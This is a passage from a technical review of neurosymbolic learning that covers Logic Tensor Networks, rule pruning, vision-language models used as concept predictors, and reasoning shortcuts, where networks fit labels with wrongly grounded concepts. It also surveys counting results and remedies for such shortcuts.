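An LTN can reward a network for predicting complications for every patient. As in the dog-and-cat classifier, the labels enter the objective as just two rules, one for the positive cases and one for the negative cases. Suppose there are also eight domain rules of the form "if the patient's oxygen is low, there will be complications". A network that predicts complications for everyone satisfies all eight, as well as the label rule for positive cases. It breaks only the label rule for negative cases, and the overall satisfaction score can stay high when one rule in ten is broken. De Santis and colleagues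 call this vacuous satisfaction. Mined rules are also only tendencies with exceptions, and they can conflict with the labels or with each other.

The two-stage method first trains for five passes through the data with a weight of 0.8 on the labels and 0.2 on the domain rules, so that the network learns something about outcomes before the rules can dominate. It then scores each rule on separate validation cases:

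score = mean satisfaction × e^(−λ · variance of satisfaction)

With λ = 2, a rule with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.88. A rule that half the cases satisfy completely and the other half break completely has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.30. The method drops rules that score below a threshold and trains for 50 more passes with the remaining rules.

This score measures how well a rule agrees with the partly trained network, which is a poor guide to whether the rule is true or useful. A rule whose condition never occurs gets a perfect score and stays. A legal requirement that staff often ignored in the past may score badly and be removed, even though De Santis and colleagues cite mandatory rules that past data may contradict as a motivation for their work.

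They also removed the weighting and the pruning together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. However, the models did not collapse during the last 50 passes, which used the ordinary unweighted loss, so the early head start or the pruning must have been enough to prevent collapse.

The researchers also tested the models on data enriched with cases that follow the rules. In the sepsis log, such cases made up 4% of the training cases and 32% of the test cases. Two-stage training raised the LSTM's F1 score from 73.3 ± 3.3 to 90.0 ± 3.0 and the Transformer's from 74.7 ± 1.8 to 87.4 ± 0.9. On the traffic fines, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.6 points. The test is relevant to a hospital that is about to enforce a procedure it used to neglect. But the researchers picked the added cases because the rules and the labels agree on them, which favours any model trained with those rules.

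### Noisy facts and faulty rules

*Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) tested increasing levels of noise in the facts to which rules apply, whereas the process-monitoring study did not gradually increase the share of bad rules. A program had to work out from the noisy facts which operation, such as addition, multiplication or XOR ("exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true), connects the inputs to the labels. Over ten runs, performance stayed almost level and then dropped sharply, between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and XOR, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication. The drop therefore could not be predicted from the good results at moderate noise.

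Imperfect rules can still be useful if the model treats them as tendencies. Dickens and colleagues tested NeuPSL, which gives each rule a weight, on citation networks of scientific papers, where the rules do not hold strictly. Adding the rules produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy (p < 0.05).

A concept predictor can learn to compensate for a faulty rule when the logic layer applies that rule strictly. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a task of naming plants from photographs of leaves. The rules, a decision tree from a plant database, use the leaf's edge, shape and texture, which are often hard to see in a photograph. The researchers used Scallop to train a network through these rules and compared it with Gemini, a large general-purpose model not trained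 on the task.

The researchers then took leaves that only the Scallop network had identified correctly and asked people to check the concepts it had predicted. Most people disagreed with the network about the edge (59%) and the shape (60%), and they hardly agreed with each other about texture. The network had learned to output whatever values made the decision tree return the right plant. Label accuracy can therefore stay high even when the rules are unsuitable, and a designer who checks only label accuracy won't notice the problem.

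### Reasoning about new combinations

A model that recognises digits might still fail to reason about them in unfamiliar puzzles. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) tested this on images of number puzzles with a new model, the Iterative Logic Tensor Network (iLTN).

The iLTN stores a probability for every possible digit in every cell of the puzzle. At each step, it adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent so that they satisfy the rules better, then moves them closer to a definite choice. It repeats this until a small network outputs a stop signal. Training compares the probabilities with the correct solution after every step. The baseline, a "grounding-only" LTN, predicts the finished puzzle from the image in a single step.

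The tests cover three kinds of generalisation, and the last two columns give the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Type | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Baseline | iLTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity composition | clues use the digits 0 to 4 | clues use the digits 5 to 9 | 8 | 62 |
| Relational composition | Sudoku, where digits must differ | KenKen, which adds arithmetic rules | 22 | 52 |
| Rule composition | easier puzzles | hard puzzles with long chains of deductions | 4 | 36 |

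Both models recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on, so perception doesn't explain the gap. A third version, an iLTN that received the correct digits instead of images, solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average than the full iLTN. Shahid and Rothe suggest that uncertain inputs during training make the learned reasoning more robust.

With 50 puzzles per test, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the gaps between the baseline and the iLTN. Scores could still vary between training runs, and the study doesn't report that variation. Both models identified the unseen digits with close to zero accuracy. The iLTN could only tell them apart, so the 62% "solved" seems to count results that obeyed the rules, whether or not the digits were right.

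Shahid and Rothe conclude that learning symbols is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generalisation. In a separate extended abstract, they say more cautiously that the two abilities are "not automatically complementary". The experiment supports the more cautious claim. The baseline had to learn to map pictures directly to solutions, and it didn't learn the reasoning. The study did not include a digit reader attached to an ordinary Sudoku program, which would solve every puzzle it read correctly, however hard.

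### Large pretrained models as concept predictors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written question and produces a text answer. Because it is already trained on huge amounts of data, it can often supply concept values without training for the task. For example, *NAVER* (2025) uses a VLM to estimate the probability that a person in a picture is wearing a blue shirt, and passes that probability to ProbLog.

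In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) attached a VLM to an exact logic layer, a combination missing from the iLTN study. Their system, VLC, uses the VLM only to identify what is in the image, and a compiled circuit then applies the rule. The tasks are to add two handwritten numbers, to compute the XOR of a row of binary digits, and to check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The images have three, five or seven digits or objects.

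The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest sizes. Every row uses the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. Fine-tuning means further training, here on the smallest images only.

| | Addition, 3 | Addition, 7 | XOR, 3 | XOR, 7 | Shapes, 3 | Shapes, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 27.0 | 1.9 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| VLM alone, fine-tuned on answers | 79.7 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
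| VLC | 54.6 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| VLC, fine-tuned on concepts | 86.5 | 53.1 | 99.8 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 97.4 |

The standard deviation over five seeds was below 0.3 points in every cell. Fine-tuning on answers worked very well for images of the training size but failed on larger ones, where XOR accuracy was no better than chance. Fine-tuning on concepts generalised much better to larger images, because recognising a digit is the same task in a longer row. The circuit can't make reasoning errors, so VLC's remaining errors come from perception.

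Some of those errors don't change the answers. Two misread digits cancel out in an XOR, and many misread shapes don't affect the colour check. Without fine-tuning, VLC's concept accuracy on the largest shape images was 62.4%, but 92.2% of its answers were right.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the circuit with a 7-billion-parameter language model for the reasoning step. Accuracy on the largest additions fell to 30.7%, and accuracy on XOR stayed near 50% at every size. They also tested ViperGPT, in which GPT-4o writes a program that calls other models. It was slightly more accurate than VLC on shapes with three and five objects but almost never got the largest additions right.

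These baselines are weak by the standards of late 2026. Used alone, a larger VLM with 32 billion parameters did better on addition and shapes, but not on five-digit XOR, and far stronger models have appeared since. Adding two numbers or computing the XOR of seven digits takes only a few steps, so a circuit may give these newer models little advantage.

Whether to train a concept predictor at all is a separate choice. Stein and colleagues kept the program fixed and compared concept predictors trained through it with pretrained models that were only prompted. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best trained method and the best prompted method.

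| Task | Better method | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | trained | 11 |
| Handwritten formulas | trained | 25 |
| Plants from leaves | trained | 31 |
| Family relationships in short stories | prompted | 39 |
| Questions about scenes of simple objects | prompted | 15 |

The lead on leaves is the doubtful one, given what people thought of the trained network's concepts. The trained networks were also more sensitive to noise. Adding 3% random noise to the images lowered their accuracy by 21 points on the formulas and 11 on leaves, while the prompted model's accuracy fell by 6 points on both.

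Stein and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash both with a program and with step-by-step reasoning in text. On the stories and the scenes, accuracy stayed higher with the program as the questions became more complex. They wrote their position paper to argue for prompting, but this comparison at least uses the same model on both sides.

Other work reports similar results, with exceptions. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) reports that programs built on a VLM's concepts had the best overall results on every dataset except Bongard-OpenWorld. That dataset contains inconsistencies, which the loosely worded rules of a VLM alone handled better. One of the paper's comparisons between programs and VLM reasoning uses only a single run per model. For text, *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found that language models with 7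 to 32 billion parameters were more robust to swapped nouns when they translated a problem into formulas for a logic solver than when they answered directly. In that design, the language model writes the formulas, so a bad translation gives the solver the wrong problem.

Results on real documents are less impressive. Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026), in *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, built a system to decide whether a document sent to a German university is a valid offer. A language model with 14 billion parameters rates eight properties, such as whether there is an offer number or payment terms, and an LTN combines the ratings using rules based on the university's guidelines. The researchers averaged results over 25 training and test splits of 200 documents, 35% of which were valid offers. Each test set has only 40 documents, so one mistake changes its accuracy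 by 2.5 percentage points. They report performance comparable to existing models, and argue for the logic because it lets users trace a rejected offer to particular rules and passages of text.

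## Do the learned concepts mean what their names say?

Learned concepts often don't mean what their names say if the training data contain only labels for the final answer. A programmer assigns a concept's name to one of the network's outputs, and training never uses that name. Training only rewards outputs that give the correct label when the rules are applied, and outputs with the wrong meaning can do that too. A model that gets the labels right in this way has learned a reasoning shortcut.

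The smallest example from Marconato and colleagues is a version of MNIST addition with only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads each image separately could learn this:

| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit the network reports | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

It then calculates 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both sums are right even though every digit is wrong. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5. Since the two examples have no digit in common, 60 readings fit, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

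Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, would remove all 59. The network reads both 5s the same way, so it must read them as 5 to get 10. The 4 then follows from the sum of 9, the 3 from the sum of 8, and the 2 from the sum of 5.

### The car and the ambulance

Suppose the network in the driving task reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and never reports "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, and the training loss is as low as it would be with the correct concepts.

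The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues describe an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian. The rule permits the ambulance to go, so it drives at the pedestrian. The rule is sensible and the model applies it correctly, but the network never learned to distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

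The model's explanations are wrong even under the original rule. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the concept values indicate that it stopped for a red light, although there is none. Further training can spread the confusion. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a developer later trains the same network to stop at stop signs, and it may learn to classify those as red lights too.

### Why more data may not help

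More examples may not correct a misunderstood concept here, as they usually do in ordinary supervised learning. The rules derive "stop" from a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. If a network that reports all three cases correctly is changed to report "red light only" for every image that requires stopping, the rules still derive the same label for every image. The loss on each example therefore stays the same, however many examples there are.

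Marconato and colleagues state a general result that if the rules give the same label for different combinations of concepts, even unlimited labelled examples can't guarantee that the best-fitting network has the right concepts. This assumes the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment of concepts to images. A model that also learns its rules has even more ways to fit the labels.

A network can also fit every label while being almost certain of the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem that Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 about how many combinations of concepts a label rules out on average. Unless every label in the data rules out all combinations but one, a network can have zero label loss and arbitrarily large concept loss. In the driving task, "go" rules out three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light, but "stop" rules out only one.

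Changing the method of reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Fuzzy logic and probability both reduce to ordinary logic when every concept is certain. So if a network is certain of wrong concepts that imply the right label, it gets a perfect score under DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and a Logic Tensor Network (LTN). Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the three methods have the same shortcuts of this kind.

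The methods can differ when the network is uncertain, for example when it splits its probability equally between "pedestrian only" and "red light only", as with the red blur. A probabilistic model that can represent that exactly one of the two is present gives "stop" a probability of 1, while an LTN's product formula gives 0.75. The LTN's loss therefore favours committing to one of the two concepts, whether or not it is the correct one.

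### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for the number of shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, and let α be a map that says which combination the network reports for each g. Let β be the function that derives the label from the concepts. Then

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

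The sum covers every map the network could learn. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the map gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct map, which leaves every combination unchanged. The formula counts only shortcuts in which the network predicts concepts with certainty, and it assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label.

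The count is easy to do by hand for the driving rule, which has the form "Y = C₁ or C₂". Suppose the data include all four combinations of C₁ and C₂, and the network can learn any map.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Label | Reports that give the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | 1 |
| no | yes | stop | 3 |
| yes | no | stop | 3 |
| yes | yes | stop | 3 |

The network can make each choice independently, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit the data. One is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, if n combinations lead to a label, each can map to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. The total is the product of these numbers over all labels.

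How much harm each of the 26 shortcuts does depends on what people use the concepts for next. Under the ambulance rule, 15 of them would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight would never do that, but would make it wait at a red light for a pedestrian who isn't there. The remaining three would cause no errors, because they confuse only cases that the rule treats alike.

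The rule "Y = 2C₁ + C₂" has no shortcuts. Its four combinations of concepts give four different labels, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label reveals both concepts. The number of shortcuts is therefore 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 − 1 = 0. Few practical rules are like this, because they are usually meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

If a network reads both images in MNIST addition together, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit all 100 pairs of digits. For the full BDD-OIA task, with 21 concepts and four actions, Marconato and colleagues calculate that the number of maps has more than 900 digits. These counts show that the labels alone provide almost no protection against shortcuts. They don't measure how likely training is to end in one, since gradient descent doesn't choose among the maps at random.

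Missing data make the problem worse. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, which introduced the rsbench tests, counts the maps that fit rules about three binary digits, considering only maps in which each reported digit depends on a single true digit. When the data include all eight combinations, six maps fit the rule "all three are 1", differing only in the order of the digits, and 24 fit XOR. With a single training example, the number for XOR rises to 192. For "all three are 1", it rises to 48 if the example satisfies the rule and to 336 if it doesn't.

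### Reading each part of the input separately

All 26 shortcuts in the driving example disappear if the network predicts each concept only from its own part of the input. Suppose one part of the image can contain only a pedestrian and another only a red light. When both are absent, the label is "go", so the network must predict that both are absent. When only the pedestrian is present, the label is "stop". The network already predicts no red light for that part of the image, so it must predict a pedestrian. The same argument applies to the red light, so only the correct map remains.

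Real photographs aren't divided up this way, so a program would first have to find the pedestrian and the traffic light, and errors at that stage would affect the concepts. MNIST addition doesn't need this step because each digit already has its own image.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth's *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) analyses this more favourable case, in which one classifier reads every part of the input separately. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteed learning from labels. Among inputs whose parts all show the same value, such as 3 and 3, different values must always give different labels.

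Addition meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. XOR of two binary digits fails it, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. A classifier can therefore swap 0 and 1 throughout without changing any label. The earlier task with two coins failed for the same reason. XOR of three digits meets the condition, because three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.

The proof works because a consistent misreading eventually causes a wrong label. If the classifier sometimes reads a 4 as a 7, it will eventually misread both digits in an input with two 4s. Under addition, it then answers 14 instead of 8. This double mistake is much rarer than a single one, so the label error can be low while the concept error is higher. For an input with k parts, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the label error.

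The number of examples needed for the guarantee is correspondingly large. In the version that *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* restates, it grows in proportion to

c^(2M−2) / ε^M

where M is the number of parts, c is the number of values each part can have, and ε is the permitted concept error. Constants and logarithmic terms come on top of this. For two digits and an error of 1%, the expression equals one million, and for four digits it equals 10¹⁴. Training usually needs far fewer examples than this worst case. In the experiments described earlier, 30,000 one-digit sums were enough for an accuracy of about 99% per digit.

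A rule that fails the condition cannot guarantee the right concepts, but the same paper points out that a particular run can still learn them by luck. Some of van Krieken and colleagues' runs on pairs of different digits succeeded in this way.

Takemura and colleagues' *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If exchanging two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, the labels can't show which is which. According to Marconato and colleagues, the paper also shows that removing all such exchanges is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. More complicated rearrangements of the concepts may still satisfy the rules.

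### Shortcuts in arithmetic experiments

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn the shortcuts that the theory permits. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and LTNs on XOR of three digits and on MNIST addition, using data with every possible combination. For each method, they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the network processed the whole input at once, every XOR run learned a shortcut. For addition, 96.7% of runs did so with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the semantic loss and 100% with LTNs. When the network processed each digit separately, no run learned a shortcut, as the theory predicts.

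Separate processing doesn't help if the data omit the combinations that would expose a mistake. To show this, the researchers used a version of MNIST addition with only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits. The sums were:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12;
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12.

No pair repeats a digit or mixes even and odd digits. The sums remain correct if the network reads 0, 2 and 4 too high by some amount and 6 and 8 too low by the same amount. The odd digits work similarly. Solving the equations gives six possible readings for each group, or 36 combinations in total (Marconato and colleagues count seven for each group). A network therefore reads the five even digits either all correctly or all wrongly, and likewise the five odd ones.

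One of these readings uses only three digits. It maps 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 3, maps 2, 3, 7 and 8 to 5, and maps 4 and 9 to 7. All eight sums are still correct. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and the LTN both learned solutions that use only three digits.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for labels (L) and concepts (C). The rows marked 2024 come from rsbench, which didn't test the semantic loss.

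| Task | DeepProbLog: L | C | Semantic loss: L | C | LTN: L | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs, 2023 | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Even or odd pairs, 2024 | 94 | 6 | – | – | 66 | 5 |
| Three sums, 2023 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Three products, 2023 | 100 | 37.6 | 100 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Coloured shapes, 2024 | 87 | 25 | – | – | 77 | 35 |
| Synthetic driving scenes, 2024 | 80 | 49 | – | – | 82 | 46 |

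The task with three sums used only 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Only one incorrect reading of the digits also fits these sums, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 read as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The networks' concept scores were zero, so they did not find the correct reading even though only one alternative fit. However, DeepProbLog and the LTN also got many of the labels wrong, so not all of these failures are shortcuts in the strict sense.

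The products used the same pairs of digits. The digit 2 appears only in 0 × 2 = 0, which is true whatever digit the network predicts for the 2. The semantic loss and the LTN never classified the 2 correctly, but they did much better on the other three digits, which explains their scores close to 75.

The semantic loss has high label scores throughout, probably because the researchers had a separate part of the network predict the label from the concept outputs. That part could learn the right sum even when the reported digits didn't add up to it. The concepts learned with the semantic loss can therefore be worse than those of a shortcut, which at least satisfy the rules.

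In the Kand-Logic task, a model must decide whether two images, each containing three coloured shapes, follow the same pattern, such as all three shapes having different colours. There are three possible colours and three possible shapes, so guessing would score about 33 on the concepts. DeepProbLog scored below that while getting most of the labels right. The rules treat colour and shape alike, so a network can confuse the two and still give the right answer.

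### Shortcuts in driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog on the real photographs of BDD-OIA, because it was the only one of the three methods that guaranteed compliance with the traffic rules. They compared the usual training on labels with training the concept predictor on the annotated concepts and then combining it with the same rules.

| Training | Labels (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
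|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Concepts only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The model that predicted concepts less accurately chose the right action more often, so a developer choosing between the two by label score would pick it. For some actions, the model trained on labels assigned the same combination of concepts to many different scenes.

The score of 39.4 should be compared with the roughly 60 reached with full concept supervision, not with 100. Full supervision scored no higher partly because the annotations contain errors. In many images that permit a left turn, annotators had marked the concepts that would justify the turn as absent. The lower score also varied by about 6 points between runs, much less than the 21-point gap between the two scores.

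BDD-OIA contains no ambulances, so it can't show what happens when the rules change. rsbench therefore includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same concepts and actions. Its generator controls which objects appear together, and rsbench uses it to create a test in which the vehicle may cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives the label scores before and after the rules change.

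| Model | Ordinary rules | Emergency rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 62 |
| LTN | 82 | 72 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP features | 90 | 81 |

DeepProbLog lost 18 points and the LTN lost 10, which confirms that poor concepts transfer badly. Under the new rules, the plain network did much worse than both of these neurosymbolic models. But the network with features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, did better than both, even though it, like the plain network, has no explicit rules that a developer could replace. Good image features seem to have mattered at least as much here as explicit rules. The test doesn't separate errors caused by shortcuts from other errors in recognising the new scenes.

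Later work hasn't solved the problem for real driving images. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues list no remedy that has removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, and they report that models still predict even poorly grounded concepts with very high confidence.

These benchmark tasks were deliberately chosen to permit shortcuts, but Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to measure how common shortcuts are in real applications. Ordinary MNIST addition, with separate images and all pairs of digits, is not affected, which is why DeepProbLog's digit classifier, trained on one-digit sums, also worked on two-digit sums without further training. But driving and medicine are more like the tasks with shortcuts, because many different situations lead to the same decision and the objects don't arrive in separate images.

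### What shortcuts leave intact

A shortcut doesn't reduce label accuracy on new inputs that resemble the training data. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights stops as reliably as one that doesn't, as long as the rule stays the same. The labels also remain valid, because the logic layer applies the rule to whatever concepts it receives. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are not a problem for applications that need only accurate and valid labels.

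This holds only for combinations of concepts that appeared in training. The network that reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7 gets all the sums in its training data right. If it is then given a 2 and a 3, a pair that was not in that data, it reads both as 5 and answers 10. That answer is valid because it is the correct sum of the digits the network predicted.

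## How can wrongly learned concepts be prevented or detected?

A shortcut survives training because the network can represent it and still get every training label right. A remedy must either keep the network from representing the wrong concepts or make them raise the loss. Designers can do this by changing the rules, the data, the training objective or the network.

### Changing the rules

An extra rule helps if it is true and applies differently to the concepts the network confuses. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a red and a green light are never on together. A network that reports "red light" for every pedestrian then breaks this rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, though it could still satisfy the rule by not reporting the green light in those images. Finding such a rule takes knowledge of the domain, and sometimes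 none exists. In MNIST addition, for instance, the existing rule already defines addition completely.

A second task that uses the same concepts has a similar effect. In the earlier example with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the sums allow 60 readings of the digits. The table shows how many remain when the same two pairs have further labels.

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
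|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| all three | 1 |

Together, the sum and the product rule out the shortcut described earlier, which reads the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, because 3 × 6 is not 20. Marconato and colleagues write that only the correct reading remains, but a network can still swap the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, because swapping two digits changes neither their sum nor their product. The label for the larger digit determines the order.

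For the car, the second task could be driving under the ambulance rule. Training on the correct decisions under both rules would remove 23 of the 26 shortcuts, but it requires a second set of labels. In the other three, the model confuses a pedestrian at a red light with a pedestrian where there is no red light.

Many available rules have exceptions or mistakes, so Song and Hoehndorf (2026) add them as soft rules in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. (An ontology is a formal description of concepts and how they relate.) Their method multiplies the probability of each combination of concepts that breaks a rule by e^(−βλ), where λ is the rule's weight and β sets the strength of all the rules. With βλ = 1, "red and green together" keeps 37% of its original weight. The probability of a label is then the total weight of the combinations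 that lead to it, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

A false hard rule can give the true combination a probability of 0, and then the network can't learn from that example. A false soft rule can change the probabilities only by a limited factor, but it can still do harm. When Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the decoded concepts moved towards that shortcut.

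They also tested the method on MNIST addition with a network that could swap the left and right digits without changing the sum. A rule about the order of the digits raised the concept F1 score to 49.8, compared with about 21 for DeepProbLog. With only the other rules, the score was 26.0. When the program also used the rules and the predicted sum to decode the digits, the score rose to 91.5. The order rule was true only because the researchers had built the dataset that way, so the test shows that a well-chosen rule can help but doesn't measure how easy it is to find one.

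### Changing the data

Training on examples with new combinations of concepts can remove shortcuts without concept labels, but only if the rule gives different labels to the situations the network confuses.

Concept supervision addresses the problem directly, because predicting a wrong concept raises the loss. It requires a lot of annotation, and it guarantees correct concepts only if the annotations cover every combination of concepts. Otherwise, a flexible network could predict the right concepts for annotated combinations and wrong ones for the rest. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have more than two million combinations. If the network processes each object separately, what it learns from one combination carries over to the others.

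A few well-chosen labels can sometimes rule out every wrong reading of the concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives an example with the digits 0 to 3 and the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. If each digit must be read as a different value, eight assignments of values to digits satisfy both sums. Once a person confirms the reading of the 0, only two remain, and confirming the 1 leaves only the correct one. In general, with k shortcuts (wrong assignments that fit) and r possible values, the number of labels needed is at least log(k + 1)/log r and at most the number of concepts whose meaning is in doubt. This assumes that one label fixes a concept's meaning in every image, but a real network may need many examples to recognise the concept reliably.

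Large pretrained models can produce concept labels far more cheaply than people can. But Marconato and colleagues warn that these models get even some basic concepts wrong, which can add a lot of noise to the training data. For example, the vision-language model that Chen and colleagues used misread many shapes before fine-tuning. Random errors partly cancel out over many images, but the network learns systematic ones. If the annotating model never counts a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, the network learns to exclude such people too. Testing the network against labels from the same model would not reveal this error, so people should check at least the test labels.

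### Changing the training objective

A designer can also add a penalty that needs no concept labels. In reconstruction, a second network, called a decoder, redraws the input from the predicted concepts, and it may also receive information about style, such as handwriting. If the concept predictor reads both 2s and 5s as 4, its output no longer shows which digit the decoder should draw, and the penalty rises.

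Reconstruction can't detect a shortcut that gives each concept a different wrong name. In the MNIST task with only even or only odd pairs, 36 readings fit the sums, but only two keep all ten digits distinct. One is correct, and the other reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the decoder may need object outlines to separate a pedestrian from the background.

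Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. The program makes two slightly altered copies of each image and trains the network to assign the same concepts to both copies and different concepts to different images. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9. An entropy penalty is simpler still. It encourages the network to use all concept values about equally often across a batch instead of relying on only a few. Neither method guarantees fewer shortcuts, and neither can detect when the network consistently gives concepts the wrong names.

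*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared several of these remedies on the even-or-odd task. Some runs also included concept labels for every image of a 4 or a 9. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100.

| Added to the usual training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
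| Reconstruction and entropy | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1 | 46 | 10 |
| Entropy and labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |

If the network reads each image separately, labels for 4 and 9 rule out every shortcut in this task. A known 4 determines the 6 and the 8 through their sums, and these determine the 0 and the 2. The odd digits follow from the 9 in the same way. Yet with these labels alone, DeepProbLog scored 1, so it had not even learned the two labelled digits. The semantic loss scored 22, about what a network would get by recognising only those two. Training can therefore get stuck in a wrong solution even when the labels rule out every shortcut. Adding the entropy penalty probably helped by pushing the network away from solutions that use only a few digits.

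### Differentiable logic programming

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) changes how the rules enter the loss. The method stores the rules in a matrix, with one row for each rule and columns for every basic statement and its negation. It combines each rule's conditions with the Łukasiewicz "and", uses the result to derive the rule's conclusion, and compares that conclusion with the known label. If a rule forbids a situation, its conclusion is a special statement that must stay false.

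They also compared t-norms on ordinary MNIST addition, with 10,000 training examples and ten runs for each. With the product t-norm, the network recognised 91.7% of digits, or 90.5% when the product was calculated with logarithms. The Łukasiewicz t-norm reached 87.5% and the Gödel t-norm 82.9%. The matrix method, which doesn't use the product t-norm, reached 88.5%, so the product was again the best choice.

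The method did better in a test where the training data contained no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning from it, by never classifying a turned image as a 9. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and NeurASP, which uses a solver for logic programs, recognised none of the 6s in the test data, and the LTN recognised 7.8%. The matrix method recognised 92.3%, and DeepStochLog, which is based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On a second set of handwritten digits, these two figures fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

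Another test used the digits 0 to 4 and at first only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These leave two shortcuts, both of which misread every 2, 3 and 4. The matrix method recognised 41.1% of the test digits, the same as the share of 0s and 1s. Adding 0 + 2 removed both shortcuts, and accuracy rose to 68.3%. Accuracy reached 99.5% when 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 were also added.

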